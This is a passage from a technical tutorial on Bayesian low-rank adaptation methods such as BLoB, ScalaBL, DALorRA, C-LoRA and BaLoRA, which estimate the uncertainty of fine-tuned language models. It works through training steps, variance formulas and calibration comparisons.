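$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{q(A)}\bigl[\ln p(\mathcal{D} \mid A, B)\bigr] + \beta \sum_{ij}\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_{ij}} + \frac{\mu_{ij}^2 + \sigma_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

The first term measures how badly the sampled adapters fit the training data. The sum is the KL divergence from the prior, which gives every entry of $A$ a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$. This divergence therefore pulls the means towards zero and the standard deviations towards $\sigma_p$.

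### One training step

Take a layer with a 2 by 2 weight matrix and an adapter of rank 1, and let its two outputs serve as the logits of two options. The first option is correct. The starting values are

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix}, \quad A_\mu = (0.3,\ 0.1), \quad A_\sigma = (0.1,\ 0.1), \quad x = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}$$

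with $\sigma_p = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.1.

Suppose the noise comes out as $E = (1.0, -0.5)$. The sampled $A$ is then $(0.40, 0.05)$, and the weight matrix is

$$W = W_0 + BA = \begin{pmatrix}1.40 & 0.05\\ -0.40 & 0.95\end{pmatrix}$$

The logits are 1.45 and 0.55, so the correct option gets a probability of 0.711 and the NLL is 0.341. Backpropagation gives a gradient of −0.578 for each entry of the sampled $A$. The gradient for each mean is also −0.578, and the gradient for each standard deviation is −0.578 times its own noise. The KL penalty adds its gradient, and the update moves each number in the direction opposite to its total gradient.

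| Number | Before | Gradient from the data | Gradient from the penalty | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mean | 0.300 | −0.578 | +0.075 | 0.350 |
| Second mean | 0.100 | −0.578 | +0.025 | 0.155 |
| First standard deviation | 0.100 | −0.578 | −0.075 | 0.165 |
| Second standard deviation | 0.100 | +0.289 | −0.075 | 0.079 |

$B$ has no penalty and moves to $(1.013, -1.013)$. Both means rise because that makes the correct answer more likely. The first standard deviation grows because its noise happened to help, and the second shrinks because its noise happened to hurt. Over many draws, these chance effects cancel out, but the data still has a narrowing effect, because noise that lowers the correct answer's logit increases the loss more than equally large noise in the other direction reduces it.

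The full algorithm also varies the signs of the noise between the examples in a batch, so that they don't all share one draw. It trains the square root of each standard deviation instead of the usual parameter, which makes small standard deviations grow faster. In a test with the KL penalty alone, they approached the prior's standard deviation in about 5,000 steps, the length of fine-tuning, while the usual parameterisation took nearly 100,000. An older method, Bayes by Backprop, also learns a Gaussian for each entry of $A$ but uses the slower parameterisation. On ARC-Challenge its ECE was 26.2%, against 29.0% for the plain adapter and 9.6% for BLoB, although some other settings differed too.

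Learning the spread during training also improved the mean weights. On Winogrande-small, the plain adapter had an ECE of 29.8%. BLoB had 20.6% when Wang and colleagues used only the mean weights, and 9.4% when they averaged ten samples. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from better mean weights and required no sampling at test time. Using only the mean weights was also slightly more accurate, at 70.9% against 69.1% with sampling.

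### The weight on the KL penalty

The number $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts against the data. A simplified case with one weight shows its effect. Suppose the data alone favour a value of 0.3, the training loss rises around it as a parabola with a curvature of 75, and the prior has a standard deviation of 0.2. Minimising the loss then gives

$$\mu = 0.3 \times \frac{75}{75 + \beta/\sigma_p^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2} + \frac{75}{\beta}$$

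| $\beta$ | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.299 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.197 |

With $\beta = 1$, the variance has the same form as in Laplace-LoRA. Lowering $\beta$ has the same effect as repeating the data, so with $\beta = 0.01$, 640 training examples count as 64,000. The standard deviation becomes so small that the sampled adapters are almost identical, and averaging them no longer reduces overconfidence. With $\beta = 100$, the mean is close to zero and the weight is mostly noise. If this happens throughout the adapter, the model loses what it learned in fine-tuning and its accuracy falls. $B$ can grow to make up for smaller means in $A$, but that amplifies the noise equally.

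The choice matters because the penalty sums over the entries of $A$, while the data term sums over the training examples. An adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 2.1 million entries in its $A$ matrices. With BLoB's starting values, the KL divergence is roughly 4 per entry, or more than 8 million in total. A model that gives both answers equal probability on all 640 examples of Winogrande-small has a total NLL of only 444.

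Wang and colleagues vary the penalty's weight during training, doubling it with each batch in a cycle. The last seven batches of a cycle therefore account for about 99% of the penalty, so the adapter can fit the data first and widen its distribution afterwards. They also use longer cycles for small datasets and shorter ones for large datasets, because otherwise small datasets would go through many more cycles in the same number of steps.

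In an experiment on Winogrande-small, they varied the prior's standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.25 and found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. They changed the penalty's learning rate in proportion, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a wider prior from that of a stronger pull towards it.

### ScalaBL: a random scale for each rank

An adapter of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ components, each made from one column of $B$ and one row of $A$. ScalaBL, the method of *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, keeps both matrices fixed once trained and randomises only the strength of each component:

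$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s_\mu + s_\sigma \odot \epsilon)\,A$$

Here $\epsilon$ contains $r$ draws of standard Gaussian noise, so at rank 8 each layer has eight random numbers, whereas BLoB has one for every entry of $A$. The idea comes from the singular value decomposition, which TFB also uses. ScalaBL sets the starting values with this decomposition and then trains $A$, $B$, the means $s_\mu$ and the spreads $s_\sigma$ together, again with a weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty. Samplawski and colleagues draw only one sample per training step.

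The small number of random values limits how the samples can differ. If a component has a mean strength of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, typical samples multiply it by 1.5, 2 or 2.5. This scales all the component's weights by the same factor, so its direction stays the same. BLoB's noise can change the direction of each row of $A$, though the noise is independent across entries.

### DALorRA: an on-off switch for each rank

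Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, replace the random strengths with switches. In their method, DALorRA, each component of the adapter is either on ($z_j = 1$) or off ($z_j = 0$):

$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(z)\,A, \qquad z_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\pi_j), \qquad \pi_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\phi_j}}$$

The model learns $\phi_j$, which determines the probability $\pi_j$ that the component is on. The KL penalty pulls each $\pi_j$ towards a prior probability $p_0$, which is also its starting value:

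$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{j=1}^{r}\left[\pi_j \ln\frac{\pi_j}{p_0} + (1-\pi_j)\ln\frac{1-\pi_j}{1-p_0}\right]$$

A switch that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth substitute. It draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$z_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\phi_j + \epsilon_j)/\tau}}, \qquad \epsilon_j = \ln\frac{u}{1-u}$$

If $\phi_j = 1$, the component is on with probability 0.73. A draw of $u = 0.2$ gives $z_j = 0.40$ when the temperature $\tau$ is 1, and $z_j = 0.02$ when $\tau$ is 0.1. A lower temperature therefore gives values closer to 0 or 1, but the gradient vanishes for most draws. At test time, the method samples ten binary masks and averages the resulting predictions.

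Unlike dropout on the ranks, DALorRA learns the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues compared it with switching off a fixed number of randomly chosen components out of eight. Switching off many components greatly reduced accuracy on OpenBookQA and on Winogrande-medium, a larger version of Winogrande-small, but slightly improved it on ARC-Easy. Even the best fixed number for each dataset did worse than the learned probabilities.

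The method's full name is Data-Adaptive Lower-Rank Adaptation, where "data-adaptive" means adapted to the training dataset. The probabilities differ between datasets and layers, but after training they are the same for every question. Computing the distribution from the input requires an extra network.

A switch also ties a component's uncertainty to how often the model uses it, since the variance is $\pi_j(1-\pi_j)$. A component that is on 99% of the time hardly varies, and the variance is largest when the component is on half the time. ScalaBL, by contrast, can set the mean and the spread separately. DALorRA also samples its switches independently, so it cannot learn that two components are only useful together.

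### Bayesian-LoRA: a small random matrix behind each factor

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, start from Gaussian processes, which treat a large set of unknown values as jointly Gaussian. A sparse Gaussian process summarises them with a few inducing variables. Once these are known, the correlations determine the expected values of all the others. If the unknown values are the entries of a weight matrix and the inducing variables form a small matrix $U$, the expected weight matrix is

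$$\mathbb{E}[W \mid U] = T_r\,U\,T_c$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a 9 by 9 $U$, $T_r$ is 4,096 by 9 and $T_c$ is 9 by 4,096, the same shapes as $B$ and $A$ in an adapter of rank 9. Both products are bilinear, meaning each is linear in either outer matrix when the rest stays fixed.

Lin and colleagues call this a structural isomorphism but stress that the two are not algebraically equivalent. An ordinary adapter can set every entry of $B$ and $A$ freely, while $T_r$ and $T_c$ follow from the covariances of the Gaussian process. The method also doesn't use $T_r U T_c$ as the adapter itself. It gives $A$ and $B$ a small random matrix each, samples both factors and multiplies them, so the update keeps the usual form $BA$:

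$$A \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(T_r^A U^A T_c^A,\ \lambda^2 \Sigma_A\bigr), \qquad B \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(T_r^B U^B T_c^B,\ \lambda^2 \Sigma_B\bigr)$$

Most of the structure in the randomness comes from $U^A$ and $U^B$, and $\lambda$ scales the noise that remains. If the distributions of the two small matrices shrink to single points and $\lambda$ goes to zero, the result is an ordinary adapter. The training objective discourages that limit, because besides a KL penalty on the small matrices it contains the term

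$$\frac{D}{2}\bigl(\lambda^2 - 1 - 2\ln\lambda\bigr)$$

where $D$ is the number of entries in all the $A$ and $B$ matrices. The term is zero at $\lambda = 1$ and grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. With 4.5 million entries, halving $\lambda$ from 1 costs about 1.4 million, so at full weight this term would keep $\lambda$ very close to 1. The learned covariances $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ would then set the size of the remaining noise.

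The distribution of $U$ needn't be Gaussian. Lin and colleagues start with Gaussian samples and pass them through a normalizing flow, an invertible function trained to reshape the distribution. On OpenBookQA, a flow with one layer raised accuracy from 79.0% to 81.6% and lowered the NLL from 0.58 to 0.49, but the ECE fell only from 5.8% to 5.7%. With four layers, the ECE fell to 4.9% and accuracy to 80.9%. They also trained with label smoothing, which replaces fully certain training labels with slightly less certain ones. This discourages extreme probabilities even without a weight distribution, so it may account for some of the method's calibration.

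## How a shared weight distribution varies uncertainty between inputs

All the methods described so far use one distribution over weights for every question. Rahmati and colleagues write in the abstract of the C-LoRA paper that such methods "neglect how input characteristics affect the predictive uncertainty estimates", and they kept the sentence in the NeurIPS version. The body of the paper makes a milder claim. It notes that the weight distribution stays the same for all samples and argues that this severely limits the uncertainty estimates when fine-tuning data are scarce. YunSeop Shin of Seoul National University made a stronger claim in a June 2026 seminar on the paper, saying that because the weight distribution ignores the input, "the uncertainty estimate does not adapt to each input".

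Any shared weight distribution can give two questions different uncertainty, because the model multiplies its random weights by activations, which differ from question to question. The earlier Laplace-LoRA calculation is an example.

Later papers on Bayesian adapters do little to settle this question. *BaRA* (2026), which chooses the adapter's rank from the input, credits C-LoRA with adapting uncertainty across inputs and faults Bayesian adapters as a group for their fixed rank, which is a separate issue. Lin and colleagues call C-LoRA, TFB and their own method complementary. The strong version of the claim can be checked with fairly short mathematics that predates all of these methods.

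### Variance in a single layer

Take one output of a linear layer, $h = \sum_j w_j x_j$. The weights $w_j$ are independent, with standard deviations $s_j$, and the activations $x_j$ come from the question. Multiplying a random weight by $x_j$ multiplies its variance by $x_j^2$, and the variances of independent terms add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = \sum_j s_j^2\, x_j^2$$

Suppose two weights each have a standard deviation of 0.1. The input (1, 0) gives a variance of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The input (3, 4) gives 0.01 × 9 + 0.01 × 16 = 0.25, which is 25 times as much from the same weight distribution.

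A formula from Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, separates two ways in which the input can matter. In their method, the standard deviation of each weight is proportional to its mean $\theta_j$, and a small network computes an overall noise level $\alpha(x)$ from the input. The variance is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = \alpha(x) \sum_j \theta_j^2\, x_j^2$$

A shared distribution has a constant $\alpha$, but it keeps the $x_j^2$ terms.

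The same rule applies to the adapters from the previous two sections. Component $i$ of an adapter computes one number, $(Ax)_i$, which $B$ spreads over the layer's outputs. The variances below follow from the papers' definitions of the weight distributions.

| Method | Variance of component $i$ | What changes it between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| BLoB | $\sum_j \sigma_{ij}^2 x_j^2$ | the size of each activation |
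| TFB | $\sigma_q^2 \lVert x\rVert^2 / d_i^2$ | the length of $x$ |
| ScalaBL | $s_{\sigma,i}^2\,(Ax)_i^2$ | the component's response to $x$ |
| DALorRA | $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,(Ax)_i^2$ | the component's response to $x$ |

These methods behave differently when the adapter doesn't respond to a question. If $Ax = 0$, ScalaBL and DALorRA add no noise in that layer, since they only rescale components or switch them off. That could be a weakness if the adapter fails to respond because the question is unlike anything in the training data. BLoB and TFB still add noise in cases like this. Suppose the mean weights are 1 and −1 and the input is (1, 1), so the two terms cancel. If both weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the output still has a variance of 0.02.

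Coscia and colleagues write that inputs in the null space of $A$, where $Ax = 0$, have no uncertainty. Their own formula contradicts this because it adds squares, which can't cancel. For example, with weights of 1 and −1 and $\alpha = 0.01$, the input (1, 1) satisfies $Ax = 0$, but the formula gives 0.02.

### From logit variance to confidence

For a whole network, the linear approximation behind Laplace-LoRA gives the logits a covariance of $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$. In a single layer with independent weights, the derivative of $h$ with respect to $w_j$ is $x_j$, and the expression reduces to the sum above. In a deeper network, $J(x)$ also includes how all the later layers respond. $\Sigma$ is the same for every question, so the covariance varies between questions only through $J(x)$.

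Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a standard approximation to turn this variance into a probability. For a question with two options, let $m(x)$ be the mean gap between the logits and $v(x)$ the variance of the gap. The average probability over all weight samples is then roughly

$$p(x) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z(x)}}, \qquad z(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v(x)/8}}$$

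If the mean gap is 2, a plain adapter has a confidence of 0.88. A variance of 0.5 makes the square root 1.09 and lowers the confidence to 0.86. A variance of 8 makes the square root 2.04 and lowers the confidence to 0.73.

The square root acts like the temperature $T$ in temperature scaling, except that each question has its own value. It is never below 1, so in this approximation the weight noise can lower confidence but not raise it. Kristiadi and colleagues also prove that when there are two options, this scaling doesn't change which one is chosen.

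### Comparison with a single temperature

Now take two questions with different gaps.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit gap | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Variance of the gap | 8 | 0.5 |
| Confidence of the plain adapter | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Confidence with $T = 2$ | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Confidence averaged over weights | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The plain adapter is more confident on question 1, and dividing both gaps by 2 preserves that order, but averaging over the weights reverses it. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that no choice of $T$ could reverse the order when there are only two options.

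With three or more options, a single temperature can change how questions rank by confidence. If one question has logits of 2, 1 and −5 and another has 2, 0.2 and 0.2, the confidences are 0.73 and 0.75. With $T = 2$ they become 0.61 and 0.55. The second question loses more confidence because two rival options gain probability instead of one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that such reordering can slightly improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but does not fundamentally change the quality of the uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) suggests improving a poor ranking with methods that do more than rescale the scores, including ensembles. An ensemble of adapters is a shared weight distribution, since the same few adapters answer every question.

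A new order is only better if the variance tends to be larger on the questions that the model gets wrong, and the algebra can't establish that. The main results of the C-LoRA paper don't isolate this tendency either. They are accuracy, ECE and NLL, and Rahmati and colleagues acknowledge that ECE and NLL measure the quality of uncertainty estimates only indirectly. A model with the same confidence on every question has an ECE of zero if that confidence equals its accuracy. A lower ECE for C-LoRA than for BLoB is therefore a reason to prefer C-LoRA's calibration, but it isn't evidence that BLoB's uncertainty is the same for every question.

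### Why activation length matters little in a language model

The input (3, 4) got a larger variance than (1, 0) mainly because it is five times as long. In some networks, length helps identify inputs that warrant less confidence. Kristiadi and colleagues studied ReLU networks, which combine linear layers with a function that sets negative values to zero. On a toy dataset with two classes, the plain network and the temperature-scaled one were both highly confident far from the training data. With a Laplace approximation, the network was confident near the training data and uncertain elsewhere.

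A linear classifier shows why. Suppose the gap for an input has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8. Multiplying the input by 10 raises the mean gap to 20, and the plain classifier's confidence becomes 1 to eight decimal places. But the standard deviation of the gap also grows tenfold, so the averaged confidence rises only from 0.73 to 0.76, and it stays near 0.76 however much further the input is scaled up.

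Nobody can multiply a sentence by 10, though, and language models remove most differences in length on purpose. Many use RMSNorm, which *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) writes as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{\sqrt{d}\,x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of activations and $\gamma$ is a vector of learned gains, one for each. Before the gains, every vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, or 64 if $d$ is 4,096. In geometric terms, as *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) puts it, RMSNorm projects each vector onto a sphere. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean but produces the same length, according to *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024). The gains let the length vary somewhat with direction.

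Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) point out in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that virtually all widely used language models have a normalisation layer just before the output. LLaMA and Qwen models also have one before the query and value projections, two matrices in each attention layer. Samplawski and colleagues place their adapters on these projections and on the output layer, so all their adapters receive normalised inputs.

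This matters most for TFB, whose noise is equally strong in every direction the adapter can reach, as Shi and colleagues prove. The variance of the layer's output in each of those directions is therefore $\sigma_q^2\lVert x\rVert^2$. With the noise scale of 0.0049 from the earlier example and $\lVert x\rVert = 64$, the variance is about 0.10, whatever the question.

If TFB added noise only to the output layer and the gains were all equal, $v(x)$ would be the same for every question with the same two options. The square root in the confidence formula would be constant too, and the method would amount to temperature scaling. Confidence would still differ between questions, but only because the mean gap does, so the strong version of the claim is nearly right in this case.

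### Variation from direction and from later layers

If some weights are more uncertain than others, the variance depends on the input's direction as well as its length. After the training step in the previous section, BLoB's two standard deviations were 0.165 and 0.079. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same length, but they give variances of 0.027 and 0.006.

With thousands of activations, such differences can average out. Suppose that half of the 4,096 entries in a row of $A$ have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other half 0.02, and that activation vectors have norm 64 and point in random directions. The variance of the row's output is then about 1.02 on average, and a typical input differs from that by only 1.3%. Real activations are not random, but for one kind of question to have a much larger variance, its activations must be consistently large in magnitude where the weights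 are more uncertain.

Laplace-LoRA is more likely to do this because it narrows the distribution along the ten strongest directions of the training activations. If the remaining variance along those directions is negligible, an activation with 90% of its squared length in them gets a tenth of the variance it would get wholly outside them, and one with 50% gets half. A question whose activations differ from those in training can therefore have five times the variance of a familiar one, even if their activations have equal lengths and the later layers respond equally to both.

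Those later responses are the other source of variation, and for TFB they have to provide most of it. Each layer in these models adds its output to a running vector, and the next normalisation layer divides that vector by its length. Noise of length 1, at right angles to the running vector, turns a vector of length 20 by about 3 degrees but one of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees. Normalisation therefore makes the effect of noise depend on the question, although it also evens out the inputs to the adapters. Attention and the other nonlinear parts of the network can strengthen or weaken the noise further. None of these formulas determines how much the final variance differs between questions, so that has to be measured.

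### What a fixed covariance cannot express

*Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) describes the linear approximation as a linear model whose features are the network's gradients. The approximation is also a Gaussian process, and *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) gives its measure of similarity between two inputs as $J(x)J(x')^\top$. The variance is higher for questions whose gradients are less similar to those of the training questions.

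In the Laplace example, the data constrain one weight, which has a variance of 0.01, and leave the other free, with a variance of 0.25. A question with gradient (4, 0) therefore has a logit variance of 0.16, and a question with gradient (0, 4) has a logit variance of 4. If the mean gap is 2 on both questions, the confidence is 0.87 on the first and 0.78 on the second.

Similarity to the training data is useful, but it doesn't measure the chance of an error. A question can have familiar gradients and still be ambiguous, like the sentence about Anna and Maria. Its weight variance would be low, so the model would be unsure only if the mean gap were small. Two questions with identical gradients always get the same variance, even if one is of a kind the model often gets wrong.

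Within one layer, a fixed covariance also restricts how features can combine. Suppose one activation is 1 when a question contains a negation, another is 1 when it lists an exception, and both weights have a standard deviation of 0.1. A question with either feature alone gets a variance of 0.01. A question with both gets 0.02 if the weights are independent, and at most 0.04 if they are perfectly correlated. If the model answers correctly when either feature appears alone but fails when they occur together, this layer cannot give the combination a wide spread while keeping the spread narrow for each feature alone. An earlier layer would have to compute a separate feature for the combination.

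Changing the prior precision doesn't remove these restrictions. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, note that tuning this one number allows only a very limited form of calibration. They instead keep the weight distribution shared and add hidden units to a trained network as new sources of uncertainty. Weights of zero connect these units to the original ones, so the predictions stay the same. The Laplace approximation still gives each zero weight a variance, which affects the logits whenever the added unit is active. For example, if a unit feeds directly into the logit gap through a zero weight with a standard deviation of 0.5, it adds nothing to the gap's variance when its activation is 0, and it adds 4 when its activation is 4.

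Kristiadi and colleagues train the added units to keep predictions certain on ordinary data and make them uncertain on a set of outliers. This requires examples of outliers, and the units learn to react to whatever distinguishes those particular examples. The method does show that training a shared distribution can include an objective for where its predictions should be uncertain.

C-LoRA computes its weight distribution from the activations, so like any method that works from them, it cannot separate two questions whose activations are identical. However, it is not bound by the sum of squares. A small network could learn to assign a wide spread to questions that combine a negation with an exception, and a narrow spread to questions that contain only one of the two, if the fine-tuning data contain enough such questions.

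## Making the weight distribution depend on the input

A shared distribution fixes the spread of every weight before a question arrives. C-LoRA, BaLoRA and BaRA add a trained network that computes part of the distribution from the question. In C-LoRA, this network sets a mean and a spread for every random number in a layer. In BaLoRA, it sets one noise level per layer. In BaRA, it sets the strength of each rank component and how much that strength varies.

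### C-LoRA: a small random matrix between B and A

Rahmati and colleagues insert an $r \times r$ matrix $E$ into the adapter and make its distribution depend on the input:

$$h = (W_0 + B\,E_x A)\,x, \qquad E_x \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu_E(x),\ \Omega_E(x)^2\bigr)$$

$\mu_E$ contains a mean for each entry of $E$, and $\Omega_E$ contains a standard deviation for each. At rank 8, $E$ has 64 random entries regardless of the layer's width, whereas BLoB has 32,768 for a layer with 4,096 inputs. The diagonal matrix in ScalaBL can only rescale the components of $Ax$, while a full $E$ also mixes them. The entry in row 1 and column 2 of $E$ determines how much the second component of $Ax$ contributes to the coefficient on the first column of $B$.

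A small network in each adapted layer computes the means and standard deviations. It takes the $r$ numbers in $Ax$, passes them through 64 hidden units that set negative values to zero, and outputs $2r^2$ numbers. At rank 8, it has 8 inputs and 128 outputs. Rahmati and colleagues reuse features the main model has already computed, because learning features of language from scratch would be hard and take a lot of computation.

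The drawback of this saving is that two tokens with the same $Ax$ get the same distribution in that layer, even if their full activations differ. And because $E$ multiplies $Ax$, a token with $Ax = 0$ gets no noise from the layer, whatever the network outputs. ScalaBL and DALorRA have the same weakness.

### One token through a rank-2 layer

Take a layer with three inputs and three outputs, and a token whose activation vector is $x = (1, 0, 2)$. Let $W_0x = (2, 1, 0)$ and

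$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 1 & 0.25\\ 1 & 0 & -0.25\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first step gives $z = Ax = (1.0,\ 0.5)$. Suppose the small network has just two hidden units, $u_1 = \max(0, z_1 - z_2)$ and $u_2 = \max(0, z_2 - z_1)$. For this token they are 0.5 and 0. Let its outputs be

$$\mu_E = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.4u_1\\ 0.4u_2 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

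and a standard deviation of $0.1 + 0.2u_1 + 0.8u_2 = 0.2$ for every entry. Now draw four standard Gaussian numbers, scale them by 0.2 and add them to the means:

$$E_x = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + 0.2\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -1.0\\ 1.5 & 0.0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 0.0\\ 0.3 & 1.0\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $E_x z = (1.1,\ 0.8)$. Multiplying this by $B$ gives $(1.1,\ 0.8,\ 0.3)$, and adding $W_0x$ gives the layer's output, $(3.1,\ 1.8,\ 0.3)$. With the mean matrix instead of the sampled one, the output would be $(3.1,\ 1.5,\ 0.6)$.

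Each number in $E_xz$ has a variance of $0.04 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.05$. Suppose a second token has the two activations swapped, $z = (0.5,\ 1.0)$. Its hidden units are 0 and 0.5, the standard deviation rises to 0.5, and the variance is $0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.31$, about six times as large. If both tokens shared one weight distribution with independent entries, the variance could grow at most fourfold, because neither squared activation grows by more than a factor of four.

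### Training C-LoRA

The training loss is a negative ELBO with one KL term for each example:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[-\mathbb{E}_{q(E \mid x_i)}\ln p(y_i \mid x_i, E) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(E \mid x_i)\,\|\,p(E)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The prior $p(E)$ is a fixed Gaussian. If every entry has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the KL divergence is 5.5 for the first token in the example and 2.3 for the second, because the second token's spread of 0.5 is closer to the prior's than the first token's spread of 0.2.

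BLoB has a single KL term for the whole dataset, so the prior counts for less with each additional example. In C-LoRA, the number of KL terms grows with the data. Suppose a model has one random weight with a prior standard deviation of 1, and each example adds a curvature of 3 to the loss. A shared distribution fitted to 512 examples has a variance of $1/(1 + 3 \times 512)$ and a standard deviation of 0.026. If each example has its own distribution, the variance is $1/(1+3)$ and the standard deviation stays at 0.5 regardless of the number of examples. A real network produces all these distributions with the same parameters, which ties them together, but the loss doesn't make the spread shrink merely because the dataset grows.

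Statisticians call this approach amortised inference. Training fits one network that outputs a distribution for any input, instead of fitting a separate distribution to each example. The network takes only $x_i$ because the answer $y_i$ is unknown at test time.

The small network learns from both terms of the loss, through the same reparameterisation trick as in BLoB, while $B$ and $A$ learn only from the NLL. The KL term also depends on $A$, because $Ax$ is the network's input. If $A$ learned from this term too, training could reduce the penalty by changing $A$ until the network's outputs looked more like the prior, without improving the answers. Rahmati and colleagues give the simpler reason that leaving out the KL term keeps the training of $B$ and $A$ supervised and makes their gradients less noisy. Their formula for these gradients also holds the sampled $E$ fixed, which ignores $A$'s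 effect on the distribution of $E$. The updates therefore don't follow the exact gradient of the ELBO.

Each training step uses one sample of $E$ per example, with the same kind of random sign changes as in BLoB. Most of the training runs last 1,500 steps. Every 100 steps, Rahmati and colleagues test the model on the held-out fifth of the training data, and they keep the version with the lowest value of

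$$(1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{ECE}$$

This rule can favour calibration over accuracy. It would select a model with 60% accuracy and an ECE of 7% (a score of 0.028) over one with 70% accuracy and an ECE of 10% (0.030).

### Dependence between layers, and prediction

The noise in one layer affects the distributions in the layers after it. If $x^{l-1}$ is the output of layer $l-1$, the joint distribution over all $L$ layers is

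$$q(E^1, \dots, E^L \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} q(E^l \mid x^{l-1})$$

In the worked example, the second output was 1.8 with the sampled matrix and 1.5 with the mean matrix. The next layer's network would get a different input in each case, so it would output different means and spreads. C-LoRA therefore has to compute the earlier layers before it can draw $E$ for a later one, whereas BLoB can draw the weights of every layer in advance.

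Rahmati and colleagues predict either by running the model with ten samples and averaging the probabilities ("M=10") or by replacing $E_x$ with its mean $\mu_E(x)$ and running the model once ("M=0").

The second version has no noise, but its update to the layer's output, $B\,\mu_E(x)\,Ax$, still depends on the input through $\mu_E(x)$. So, unlike plain LoRA's update, it cannot be merged into $W_0$ after training, and it can fit nonlinear functions of $Ax$. This makes any comparison between C-LoRA and BLoB harder to interpret, because C-LoRA's flexible mean could make it do better even if its learned spread were useless.

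### BaLoRA: one noise level for each layer

Coscia and colleagues put the noise on $A$ and make it proportional to the size of each weight:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = A_{ij} + \sqrt{\alpha(x)}\,|A_{ij}|\,\epsilon_{ij}, \qquad \epsilon_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

If $\alpha(x)$ is 0.04, every weight in the layer has a standard deviation of 20% of its size. The input can raise or lower the noise in a whole layer, but it cannot make one weight noisier relative to another.

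For language models, BaLoRA runs the whole prompt through a frozen copy of the pretrained model. A trained network with two hidden layers of 256 units takes the last token's final hidden vector and outputs one number for each adapted layer. The softplus function, $\ln(1 + e^v)$, makes these numbers positive. All tokens in a prompt therefore share the same $\alpha$ in a given layer, whereas the C-LoRA formulas give each token its own distribution. BaLoRA's network does, however, receive a full hidden vector instead of the few numbers in $Ax$.

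The noise makes each number in $\tilde{A}x$ a sum of independent Gaussians, so its distribution has a closed form. For number $i$, the variance formula from the previous section becomes

$$s_i(x) = \alpha(x)\sum_j A_{ij}^2\, x_j^2$$

and since $B$ has no noise, the layer's output is Gaussian too:

$$h \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl((W_0 + BA)x,\ B\,\mathrm{diag}(s(x))\,B^\top\bigr)$$

With the $A$ and $x$ from the C-LoRA example and $\alpha = 0.04$, the two sums are 0.5 and 1.25, so the variances are 0.02 and 0.05. The input $(2, 0, 1)$ has the same length as $x$, but with the same $\alpha$ its variances are 0.04 and 0.16. So the output variance would depend on the input even if $\alpha$ were constant.

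### Sampling BaLoRA in r dimensions

Sampling the output directly would require a covariance matrix with 4,096 rows and columns for a layer of that width. Sampling $\tilde{A}$ would require a random number for each of its entries. Coscia and colleagues avoid both by adding the noise between $A$ and $B$:

$$h = W_0x + B\bigl(Ax + \sqrt{s(x)} \odot \epsilon\bigr), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_r)$$

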